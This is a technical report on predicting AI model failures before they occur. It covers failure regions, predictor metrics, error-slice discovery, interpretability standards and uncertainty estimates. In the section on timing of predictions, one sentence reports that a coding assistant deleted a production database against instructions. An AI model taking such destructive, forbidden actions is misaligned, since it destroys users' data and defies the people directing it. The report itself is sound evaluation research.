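# Predicting Where an AI Model Will Fail Before It Meets the Failing Input

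## What a failure region is and how advance prediction is measured

Failure prediction is the attempt to say how often or where an AI model will go wrong before it does. A model here is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a large language model, which produces text in reply to text. Nobody can tell by inspecting such a program which requests it will handle badly, so developers usually run it on a few thousand sample questions and report the share it answers correctly. People who rely on a model for medical or engineering work often need to know which future questions it will get wrong, but that share is an average and doesn't identify them.

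Researchers in several fields work on this problem. Some measure how uncertain a model is about an answer. Others train a second program to predict from the question alone whether the model will succeed. Interpretability researchers, who study the inside of trained networks, look for mechanisms or arrangements of concepts whose weak points imply particular errors. Researchers in capability elicitation try to get a model to show the most it can do, which helps distinguish abilities it lacks from abilities it has but did not show. Statistical forecasters extrapolate from small tests to failures too rare to show up in them. Developers simulate a deployment before release and count the failures. Researchers in formal verification try to prove mathematically that a specified set of inputs contains no failures.

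In machine learning, a "prediction" is whatever a model outputs, while in science it is a testable expectation about what will happen under stated conditions (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*). This report uses the scientific sense, so a prediction here is a claim about the model that can turn out to be false.

### Failures and failure regions

A model is a function that takes an input x, such as a question, an image or a long conversation, and returns an output f(x). A failure is an output that does not meet a stated standard, which may be a correct answer, a safety rule or a formal property such as "the dose is never negative". Whether an output counts as a failure depends on the standard, since an accurate guide to picking locks can pass a test of correctness but break a safety rule. A model's failure region under a given standard is the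 set of all inputs on which it fails.

The idea of a failure region comes from software testing. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs*, note that a program's failure region is fixed once the code is written but remains unknown until testing. The region may form a solid block, a narrow strip or scattered points, and according to *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020), testers encounter blocks and strips more often than points. This helps testers, because inputs close to a failing one will then probably fail too. But closeness is harder to define for sentences than for numbers, which accounts for much of the difficulty of locating a language model's failures.

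A useful failure rate for a language model is the chance that an input drawn from the input distribution falls in the failure region. The input distribution weights each input by how often it comes up. Software testers define the failure rate without this weighting, as the number of failing inputs divided by the number of possible inputs. That figure would mean little for a language model, because most possible strings of text are gibberish that no one will type. When the mix of inputs changes, which researchers call distribution shift, the weighted rate can change even though the model and its failure region stay the same.

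Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times with this randomness switched off wherever the model allowed it, but outcomes still varied, for reasons such as rounding in the hardware. Strictly speaking, then, each input has a probability of failure, and the failure region contains the inputs whose probability exceeds some chosen level.

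### Why a rate does not give a location

Suppose two programs that add whole numbers each get about 1% of a 10,000-sum test wrong. In 100 of these sums, a carry runs through four or more digits, as in 9,999 + 1, where every column passes a 1 to the next. One program, the random adder, has a 1% chance of getting any sum wrong, easy or hard. The other, the carry adder, gets all 100 long-carry sums wrong and the rest right.

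An engineer who knows the carry rule can send those 100 sums to a calculator, and the carry adder will get the rest right. No such rule predicts the random adder's errors, but if they are independent, a majority vote over three runs cuts its failure rate from 1% to at most 0.03%. Voting doesn't help the carry adder, because it gives the same wrong answer every time. If both programs are then used for a bookkeeping job in which 30% of sums have long carries, the carry adder's failure rate rises to 30% while the random adder's stays at 1%.

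Something similar happens in trained networks. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to classify strings of parentheses. The training strings fitted two different rules, one that only counts opening and closing marks and one that requires proper nesting. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings from the same source (in-distribution data). On strings where the two rules disagree (out-of-distribution data), some networks scored near zero by the nesting rule and others scored high, a difference the in-distribution test did not reveal.

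Real arithmetic errors fall between those of the two adders. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 from 2025, on adding pairs of random numbers up to 100 digits long. Many errors came from misaligning the two numbers. Many others were "close carry" errors, in which the model carried a 1 where the column added up to 9, or failed to carry where it added up to 10. The two types together explained 87.9% of Opus 4.1's errors and 62.9% of GPT-5's. The columns at risk of a close carry error are therefore known in advance. Errors in these columns look largely random, with a roughly constant probability p at each one, so the probability of getting through n of them is $(1-p)^n$. If p were 1%, the model would get through 15 close carries 86% of the time. An analyst could rank sums by risk but could not tell which ones will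 fail.

A sensible guess about where a model will fail can be wrong. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) found that when small networks extrapolated to 20-digit sums, almost all failures involved at least three carries, two of them in a row. Expecting long carries to be the main weakness would have been wrong for the later models in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026). It reports accuracy of 96.8–100% on sums where a carry crosses every digit, and its lowest accuracy, 65.6–73.8%, on sums whose digits suggest a long carry without producing one.

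How predictable a model is therefore depends partly on who is predicting. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, each of which succeeds on 62.5% of journeys. One system's failures follow the windingness of the road and another's follow the fog, so a single measurement forecasts either quite well. Two more need both measurements, and the last two show no simple pattern in either. The paper defines unpredictability as the smallest expected error that any predictor within a fixed budget can achieve:

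$$Q = \min_{\hat p \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,S(\hat p(x), v)\,]$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the family of predictors the analyst has the resources to use, $v$ indicates whether the model succeeded, and $S$ penalises the gap between forecast and outcome. If a model's addition errors depend on carries, they look random to an analyst who has not considered carries.

### The parts of a network

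Some predictors use only the question. Others take their evidence from inside the network, and these need some vocabulary.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or groups of digits, and writes its answer one token at a time. The way it splits text can affect where it fails. GPT-5 splits long numbers into groups of three digits, and Bie and colleagues found it more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

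Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which are set during training. Most language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. At each token's position, the transformer keeps a running list of activations called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this stream and adds its result to it. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions by giving each earlier token an attention weight and mixing in its content in proportion to that weight. A circuit is a set of components, such as attention heads, that together carry out an identifiable computation.

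A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical one. It takes the residual stream h at one layer, rescales it and computes a score $s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the score is high near a failure and low elsewhere. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain some information. Ablation tests whether the output depends on a component by removing or neutralising the component and seeing what changes. Li and colleagues ablated attention heads by forcing them to spread their weights evenly over all earlier tokens.

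### When the prediction comes and what it claims

The earliest predictions come before the failing input exists, when the forecaster has the model, its past record and perhaps a description of how people will use it.

Predictions can also be made later, when the input is known but the model has produced no output. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for predictions at this stage. It tests assessors, which estimate the chance that a language model will answer a given question correctly, without seeing its answer. The simplest assessors never run the model. Others let it process the question first. For example, *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025) predicts errors from the probabilities a model assigns to the words of its prompt.

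The last moment for prediction comes after the model has produced its output but before anyone has checked it. A predictor can then examine the answer itself, which usually makes prediction easier, but it may be too late to prevent harm. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database against instructions. Checking the finished output would not have restored the data. For long answers, it is also useful to predict failure while the model is still writing. De Negri and colleagues study responses that fall into endless repetition, and they distinguish between an alarm before the loop starts, an alarm during the loop, and a verdict on the finished text.

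Predictions also differ in what they assert. The carry adder can serve for all four kinds:

| Kind of claim | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency forecast | About 1% of next month's sums will come out wrong | A rate far from 1% |
| Location forecast | Sums with a carry through four or more digits will come out wrong | Right answers on new sums of that kind |
| Input-level prediction | 48,726 + 51,274 will come out wrong | A right answer to that sum |
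| Guarantee | No sum of two numbers below 1,000 comes out wrong | A single wrong answer in that range |

A location forecast must be made before the model runs on any input of the kind it describes; otherwise it only reports a failure already found. *Where World Models Break* (2026) describes a search for situations in which a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next in an environment, makes large errors. New inputs close to the worst cases also produced large errors, so the search had found real failure regions. A list of such regions is useful, but it doesn't show how often a deployed system would enter them.

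A guarantee covers every input in its region, including those that no tester would think to try, but implies nothing about inputs outside it. Clean test results are much weaker, because a model that fails on 1% of inputs will still pass 300 random tests in a row about one time in twenty.

Any of these claims counts only if it holds on held-out failures, meaning failures that were not used to build, tune or choose the method. PredictaBoard, for example, reserves part of one question set for testing and uses a different set of 5,761 questions to check whether an assessor still works out of distribution. A method must also beat a baseline, meaning a simple predictor such as the model's own confidence or last year's failure rate.

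### Scoring a predictor

Most input-level predictors produce a risk score, and the user picks a threshold above which inputs are flagged. Recall is the share of failures that are flagged, the false-alarm rate is the share of successes that are flagged, and precision is the share of flagged inputs that turn out to be failures.

Suppose a model handles 10,000 inputs and fails on 200 of them. A flag catches 80% of the failures and raises false alarms on 10% of the successes. It therefore marks 160 failures and 980 of the 9,800 successes, 1,140 inputs in all, of which only 14% are failures. Six flags in seven are wrong, although both of the flag's own percentages look respectable. In general, for a failure rate r, recall t and false-alarm rate a,

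$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,t}{r\,t + (1-r)\,a}$$

If half of all inputs failed, the same flag would have a precision of 89%. If one input in 10,000 failed, its precision would be below 0.1%. Medicine has long dealt with this problem when screening for rare diseases. *Cardiac amyloidosis detection from a single echocardiographic video clip* describes an AI screening tool for a heart disease that affected 1% of the patients in one dataset. The tool caught 89% of cases and correctly cleared 96.2% of patients without the disease, but only 24% of its positive results were correct.

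The flag is still useful. The 8,860 inputs without one contain 40 failures, so removing the flagged inputs lowers the failure rate from 2% to 0.45%. Pacchiardi and colleagues base their main score on this use. They set a tolerable error rate and measure what share of inputs the model can keep while staying below it.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a predictor's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The yes-or-no flag above has an AUROC of 0.85 whether failures make up half the inputs or one in 10,000. This makes AUROC useful for comparing predictors across models with different failure rates, but it doesn't show how many flags will be false.

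The precision-recall area, which averages precision over all levels of recall, does reflect the failure rate. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) shows that guessing scores the failure rate, which would be 0.02 in the example. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) gives a case where AUROC is 0.95 but average precision, a common way of computing the precision-recall area, is only 0.32. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that rare failures do not in themselves make the precision-recall area the better measure, although many researchers conclude that they do. Correcting the order of two neighbouring inputs improves AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but improves the precision-recall area more near the top. The top matters most to a team that can inspect only the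 riskiest few inputs, but a team for which a missed failure is a disaster should worry about failures with low scores, however rare failures are.

A predictor's precision can also be high mainly because failures are common. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) tested a probe that reads a model's activations on corrupted prompts before the model answers. Its AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.80, lower than that of the flag above, but 58–77% of the inputs it ranked in the riskiest 10% were failures. The models failed often overall, on between a sixth and a half of inputs, judging by the reported figures.

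Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a predictor assigns a 20% risk of failure to a set of answers, about 20% of them should fail. A common measure sorts forecasts into bins and averages the gap between stated and observed rates. A calibrated forecast may still be useless for choosing between inputs. Someone who forecasts a 1% risk for every sum the carry adder receives is perfectly calibrated on the original test but has an AUROC of 0.5. This forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a success), would be 0.0099, which is close to the ideal of zero only because failures are rare. When Rabanser and colleagues asked 15 models to rate their confidence after each task, they found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but on GAIA, a benchmark of general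 assistant tasks, the models' ability to tell their own successes from their failures had not.

None of these measures accounts for how early a warning comes. De Negri and colleagues trained probes at each layer of a language model to detect repetition loops, and AUROC exceeded 0.96 at every layer. But the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as many of the 256 tokens just before a loop began as the probe at the worst layer. Even a rule that fires only when a response hits its length limit had an almost perfect AUROC, because every looping response runs to the limit, although by then the loop has used up the whole response.

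## Explaining a known failure and predicting a new one

Explaining a failure means giving a reason for errors that someone has already observed, while predicting one means stating what will happen on inputs that nobody has run. The sentence "The network misses stop signs in snow" can summarize twenty photographs from last winter or predict where the network will fail next winter. An analyst who has checked it only against those twenty photographs has evidence only for the summary.

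### Why a good explanation may predict nothing

Many explanations fit any given set of errors. Lee and colleagues imagine a program that translates English into Spanish and must choose a gender for "the doctor". In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron, a single unit of the network, that is active whenever the program chooses the masculine form. The neuron may respond to the profession or to the person's sex, and both explanations fit all the data. But they lead to different predictions for a sentence about a woman doctor. The program will wrongly choose the masculine form if the neuron responds to the profession, but not if it responds to sex. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term non-identifiability for this problem, in which incompatible explanations fit the observed data equally well but can diverge without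 limit on new data.

Analysts usually choose an explanation after seeing the errors, and a long enough search will find patterns in pure chance. Suppose a model fails on 20% of inputs at random, and an analyst sorts 2,000 test inputs into 100 topics of 20 each. The average topic will have four failures, but each topic has a 3.2% chance of having eight or more. On average, about three topics will have that many by luck, and there is a 96% chance that at least one will. On new inputs from those topics, the model will still fail 20% of the time.

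The dead salmon in the paper's title comes from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead fish in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that predicted emotional scenes, because it did not correct for the number of regions it searched. The 2025 paper repeats the exercise on BERT, a language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. An uncorrected analysis of 300 sentences from film reviews still linked some of the model's activations to whether the review was positive.

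Finally, an explanation that fits the data it was based on can still be wrong about other data. Lee and colleagues cite researchers who used chat-formatted text to find an internal feature linked to a chat model's refusals. The feature did not carry over when the same model read ordinary web text, so an explanation of refusals based on it would not have helped predict the model's behaviour on web pages.

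### Error-slice discovery

Error-slice discovery turns observed errors into descriptions of where a model is weak. A slice is a set of inputs that share an attribute, and an error slice is one on which the model's average error exceeds its overall average by more than a chosen margin. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of networks that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Some rely on the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment, so they often make errors on patients without one. If hospital records don't indicate which X-rays show a drain, researchers can't simply sort the images by that attribute. The search also needs images from outside the training set, because networks make very few errors on their training data, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out.

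Domino, a method by Eyuboglu and colleagues, has three steps. The first converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. For photographs, Domino uses CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, which gives similar embeddings to images and phrases with similar meanings.

The second step groups the images into clusters. Each cluster has a typical embedding, a typical correct label and a typical answer from the model under study. The fit between image i and cluster j is

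$$P(S_j)\;P(z_i \mid S_j)\;P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\;P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where $P(S_j)$ is the cluster's share of the data, $z_i$ is the embedding, $y_i$ the correct label and $\hat y_i$ the model's answer. A larger γ puts more weight on a shared type of error and less on a shared appearance. An algorithm adjusts the clusters until they fit the whole dataset as well as possible, and Domino keeps those in which answers and labels differ most.

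In the last step, Domino describes each cluster. It averages the cluster's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class. For a cluster of broccoli pictures the model missed, this removes what broccoli pictures have in common and might leave something close to "pizza". Domino then picks from thousands of phrases the one whose embedding best matches the remainder.

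Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a known weak slice, meaning a group of inputs the model handled badly. For example, they made one kind of image rare in training or gave it wrong labels. Domino found 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On everyday photographs, the top phrase it chose to describe a slice was the slice's name or a synonym in 35–41% of cases, depending on the type of slice. A simple baseline that sorted images by correct label and model answer beat Domino's clustering when the weakness came from a misleading correlation. These tests measure how well a method recovers a planted weakness. They don't test whether people can use its output to predict where an ordinary model will fail.

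### Testing the descriptions

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) studied that question experimentally in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. They trained an image network on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and chose five objects it sometimes missed: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino, PlaneSpot (a similar algorithm) and a baseline that picked errors at random each produced four slices per object, 60 in all. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices, with up to 20 images from each. For every slice, they described a group of images on which they thought the network did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". This gave 180 hypotheses, three per slice.

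To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to search for images that matched it and confirmed up to 40 of them by eye. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on a comparison sample of the same object. They found enough images to judge 136 of the 180 hypotheses. They repeated the check with two other ways of choosing the images.

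| Source of the slices | Correct hypotheses, main check | Range over all three checks |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors (baseline) | 35% | 20–48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41–67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53–89% |
| All | 51% | 37–68% |

Domino came first in every version of the check, and its lead over the baseline was statistically significant. PlaneSpot's lead was not significant in the main check. Slice discovery can therefore help, although about a quarter of the hypotheses based on Domino were wrong, and a third of those based on unsorted errors were right.

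Hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when most images in the slice fitted the description. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses based on the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this happens because the algorithms look for errors. Given many pictures of giraffes with zebras, an algorithm may select the ones the network got wrong and leave out the rest, so the selected pictures fit the description but misrepresent the group. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore starts from a description and collects every example that matches it.

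The students' descriptions also showed that several explanations can fit the same errors. The three students who saw each slice gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and all three disagreed on 30%.

The study only partly tests prediction. The researchers searched for matching images in the same test set that had supplied the slices, and did not try the descriptions on photographs from another source. That test set included the errors that had led to the hypotheses. The 73% is the share of claims that held up, so it doesn't measure how many weak groups nobody described.

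Image researchers still have not agreed on how to run such tests. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that the field has no standard evaluation and that error slices have no ground truth, because people label the same images differently. *CB-SLICE* (2026) ties slices to concepts the network has learned, but it needs concept labels complete enough to describe the failure, so it would have trouble with a weakness whose concept nobody had labelled.

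The closest recent tests use language models. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to name the skill each benchmark question tests, then arranges the skills in a tree from broad to narrow. A branch counts as a weakness if a statistical test puts the evaluated model's accuracy there below a chosen threshold. The method runs this test on many branches without correcting for the number of tests, but accuracy on new questions from weak branches was still generally below the threshold, including when the tree came from one mathematics benchmark and the new questions from another.

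In *TIDE*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether weaknesses found in five newer models persist on other questions. They split each of four benchmarks in half, found weak groups of questions in one half, and checked whether the groups kept the same order of weakness in the other. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, EvalTree's groups scored between 0.10 and 0.35 for three models and 0.80 for Claude Opus 4.6. For the fifth model, one weak group had no matching questions in the other half. Their own method, also called TIDE, scored between 0.80 and 0.94. It has a language model propose ways to divide the questions without seeing any results, then keeps the division that best separates successes from failures and one model from another.

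A high correlation is easy to get, because groups can keep their order of accuracy on new questions even when the weak groups are barely weaker than the rest. When Chen and colleagues picked at random among the proposed divisions, the correlation fell only from 0.94 to 0.93, but the gap between accuracy in the weak groups and overall accuracy shrank from 13.6 points to 1.5.

Chen and colleagues also moved trees between MMLU-Pro and its predecessor, MMLU. In all ten comparisons, the weak groups scored 1.6 to 11.7 points below average. The paper describes these groups in one place as weak on the benchmark the tree came from, and in another as the weakest on the benchmark it was moved to. The result would be a forecast only if the first description is correct, because the weakest of several groups scores below average whenever the groups differ at all.

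### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

Interpretability research has the same difficulty because it also offers explanations for behaviour that researchers have already seen. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argues that the field relied too much on intuition and appealing pictures, and too little on claims that could turn out false. One of its examples is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. Earlier researchers had replaced a network's weights with random ones and found that many saliency methods produced almost the same map. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which does not use the network. People found the maps convincing because they consider edges important. In one experiment, seeing saliency maps did not help people predict a network's answers, and in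 another it helped only slightly.

Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a weak hypothesis, using the example of neurons that respond to one feature, such as curves. The claim that these neurons are the "foundation" of a network's function is too vague to test. Researchers can test whether such neurons exist, but finding them would not show that the network needs them. A strong hypothesis is that ablating the curve neurons will lower accuracy on round objects, with the largest drop for the most selective neurons. It also includes a rival explanation, that the network relies on patterns spread across many neurons, in which case ablating those patterns will do more damage.

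Lee and colleagues add two demands to falsifiability. An interpretation must be reproducible, which means that it holds across repeated runs and on data unlike the original. It must also be predictive and state what will happen under conditions that nobody has yet tried. They rate four families of methods:

| Method family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simpler features | Maybe | No | Maybe |
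| Concept bottleneck models, which base their answers on concepts labelled by experts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights read as explanations | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three standards. The ratings are judgements, not experimental results, and a "yes" for reproducibility is weaker evidence than it seems. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a probe trained on the random BERT model, which had learned nothing, also detected whether reviews were positive. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomized copy of the network as a control. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that similar calls for higher standards have become common.

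### Four tests of predictive power

These arguments lead to four tests for any claim to predict failures.

1. The forecaster fixes the prediction, and the way to score it, before anyone sees the outcomes. This rules out picking whichever explanation happens to fit. Publishing the prediction in advance, a practice called preregistration, lets outsiders confirm the order of events.
2. The held-out failures are of a new kind. Fresh examples of a familiar kind show only that the method recognizes what its designers already knew about.
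3. The prediction beats a strong baseline. Domino's 73% in the human study means much more beside the 35% for random errors than it would alone.
4. The forecaster reports every miss, both forecasts that proved wrong and failures that no forecast covered. Domino overlooked most of the weaknesses planted for it, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security.

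A method can pass all four without giving any causal explanation of the failures.

### Repair without prediction

An explanation that fails these tests may still be useful, because developers often care more about fixing a failure than predicting the next one. Zeng and colleagues used the weaknesses found by EvalTree to decide which extra training questions to generate for a small language model. These questions raised the model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark 2.5 times as much as the same number of questions generated from a general description of the subject. Lee and colleagues rate concept bottleneck models "no" for prediction, but they cite one as a success at repair. That model assessed knee arthritis from X-rays, and it performed better when medical experts corrected its intermediate judgements.

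However, a successful repair is weak evidence that an explanation has located the failures. *HiBug2* reports that fixing one error slice also raised accuracy on overlapping slices, so training data aimed at a slightly wrong description can still help. If a network reads stop signs in snow as well as it does elsewhere, though, the description is badly wrong, and a company that photographs snowy stop signs all winter may gain nothing.

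Retraining can also change where a model fails. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 with its successor GPT-5.4 on DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic. Overall accuracy differed by only 0.7 points, but on questions with large numbers the newer model scored 41.2 points lower. That group of questions may be small, since a difference of 7 questions out of 17 would give the same figure. Still, a description of the old model's weak spots needs new evidence before anyone applies it to the newer one.

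## Uncertainty estimates for an input already in hand

An uncertainty estimate is a score for how likely a model is to be wrong about one particular input. Unlike an error slice, it doesn't require anyone to have noticed a pattern in past errors. But the input must already exist, and most methods work only after the model has begun or finished its answer.

### Output probabilities

A classifier, such as a network that names the animal in a photograph, computes a number $z_k$, called a logit, for each possible answer k. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

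$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature T is normally 1. The simplest confidence score is the largest of these probabilities. A language model uses the same function to choose each token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

These probabilities tend to be too high. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration had become worse even as networks became more accurate, and that the simplest remedy, temperature scaling, was often the most effective. It picks the temperature T that best fits the model's probabilities to labelled examples kept out of training. If the logits are 4, 1 and 0, the top answer has a probability of 94% at T = 1 and 74% at T = 2. The top answer stays the same, so accuracy does not change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out. When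 there are only two possible answers, the ranking of inputs by confidence doesn't change either, so temperature scaling improves calibration but has no effect on AUROC.

### Noise and ignorance

A model may be unsure because the task is noisy, as when a photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell a wolf from a dog. It may also be unsure because it is ignorant, as when the photograph is sharp but shows a breed missing from the training data. Researchers call uncertainty from noise aleatoric and uncertainty from ignorance epistemic. More training data can reduce only the epistemic kind, as Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) explain in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*

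A single probability of 50% fits either case. An ensemble, which is a group of networks that learned from the same data but started from different random weights, may be able to separate them. Suppose two networks each give "wolf" a probability of 50%. They agree that the picture is ambiguous. If one gives 100% and the other 0%, the average is again 50%, but the disagreement suggests that the training data did not settle the matter. For M networks with average prediction $\bar p$,

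$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I$$

where H is the entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is zero for a certain answer and largest when all answers are equally likely. The average entropy of the individual networks measures noise. The remainder, I, is called mutual information and measures disagreement, and therefore ignorance. It is zero when both networks give 50%, and it accounts for all of the uncertainty when they contradict each other.

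This separation has not worked well in practice. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) tested it on image classifiers in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. In place of an ensemble, they ran one network 50 times with random units switched off, which takes less compute. In theory, the noise term should catch errors better on familiar data, and the ignorance term should catch them better on unfamiliar data. The results generally matched the theory on familiar data, but the ignorance term had no such advantage on unfamiliar data.

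Training ten copies of a large language model is expensive. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists ensembles that vary only a small set of added weights. A simpler option is to ask one model the same question several times.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. Comparing their text directly would exaggerate the uncertainty, because answers can differ in wording but agree in meaning. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes three steps: sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy of the groups. Two answers belong in the same group if a separate language model judges that each entails the other.

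Suppose someone asks a model ten times where a certain composer died. Six answers mean Vienna, three mean Prague and one means Graz. *HalluScan* (2026) takes each group's share of the answers as its probability, which gives

$$H = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 if each meant something different, so this result is 39% of the maximum. If the calculation had compared exact wording instead of meaning, and the model had phrased every answer differently, the result would have been 2.30.

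Semantic entropy does not separate noise from ignorance, because a question with many right answers, such as "Name a river in France", would also produce many different answers. Still, meanings can be more informative than probabilities. For a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.81 on one benchmark for a related score that counts the different meanings among the samples, and 0.67 for the probability of the answer.

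### Stated confidence

The easiest method is to ask the model how sure it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. Fifty of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A person who guesses among four options and always states 25% would get an average Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer, but five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The Brier score also rewards correct answers, so a good score does not prove that a model can pick out its own errors.

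Some newer models have much better average calibration. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested how well models could tell AI-generated portraits from photographs. Models from June 2026 overstated their accuracy by up to 29 percentage points, while GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the leading models in July, was off by only 0.1 points. But its average confidence was just 8.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, so confidence was of limited help in deciding which answers to check.

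Good calibration on one task may not carry over to another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a chart-reading quiz. Its stated confidence averaged 97.9%, and it got 97.1% right. When it had to find answers in folders of financial documents, its accuracy was only 79–83%. Sánchez reports that models in the document test stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. For agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that stated confidence exceeded the success rate. It recommends recalibrating these scores before using them for anything other than ranking.

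### Probes that read the model's states

A probe on a model's activations sometimes gives a better-calibrated estimate than the model's stated confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied a language model that forecasts events. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. The average calibration error was 0.044 for a probe on its activations and 0.093 for its stated confidence. The probe was no better at ranking the forecasts, with an AUROC of about 0.76 for both methods.

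*Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) introduces a larger probe called Gnosis. It reads the last layer's activations at every token and the attention weights of every head. It shrinks both to a fixed size, so judging a long response takes about as much computation as judging a short one. Small networks summarize each source and combine the summaries to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. Ghasemabadi and Niu left the language model unchanged and trained Gnosis on the model's automatically marked answers to about 14,000 mathematics problems (two answers each) and 40,000 trivia questions (one each).

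The table gives AUROC for Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model tested. The reward model is a separate language model, several times larger, that other researchers trained to grade answers.

| Test | Gnosis | Entropy of output probabilities | Probe on the last token only | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Trivia | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

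MMLU-Pro is the hardest test of prediction here, because Gnosis's training data did not include academic questions of this type. For this model, Gnosis's lead over output entropy was also smallest on MMLU-Pro. The evaluation left out responses without a valid final answer, so the scores don't cover that kind of failure.

Gnosis came close to its full accuracy when given only the first 40% of a response, although it was trained on complete ones. A developer could use it to stop a response that is likely to fail. Some of this early signal may reflect the question's difficulty, which predictors given only the question can also detect.

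### Why a model can be confidently wrong

Softmax probabilities must add up to 1 over the classes a network was trained on, so a network trained only on the ten digits will divide its probability among them even when the picture shows a letter. When Ovadia and colleagues tested digit classifiers on letters, most methods still gave high-confidence predictions.

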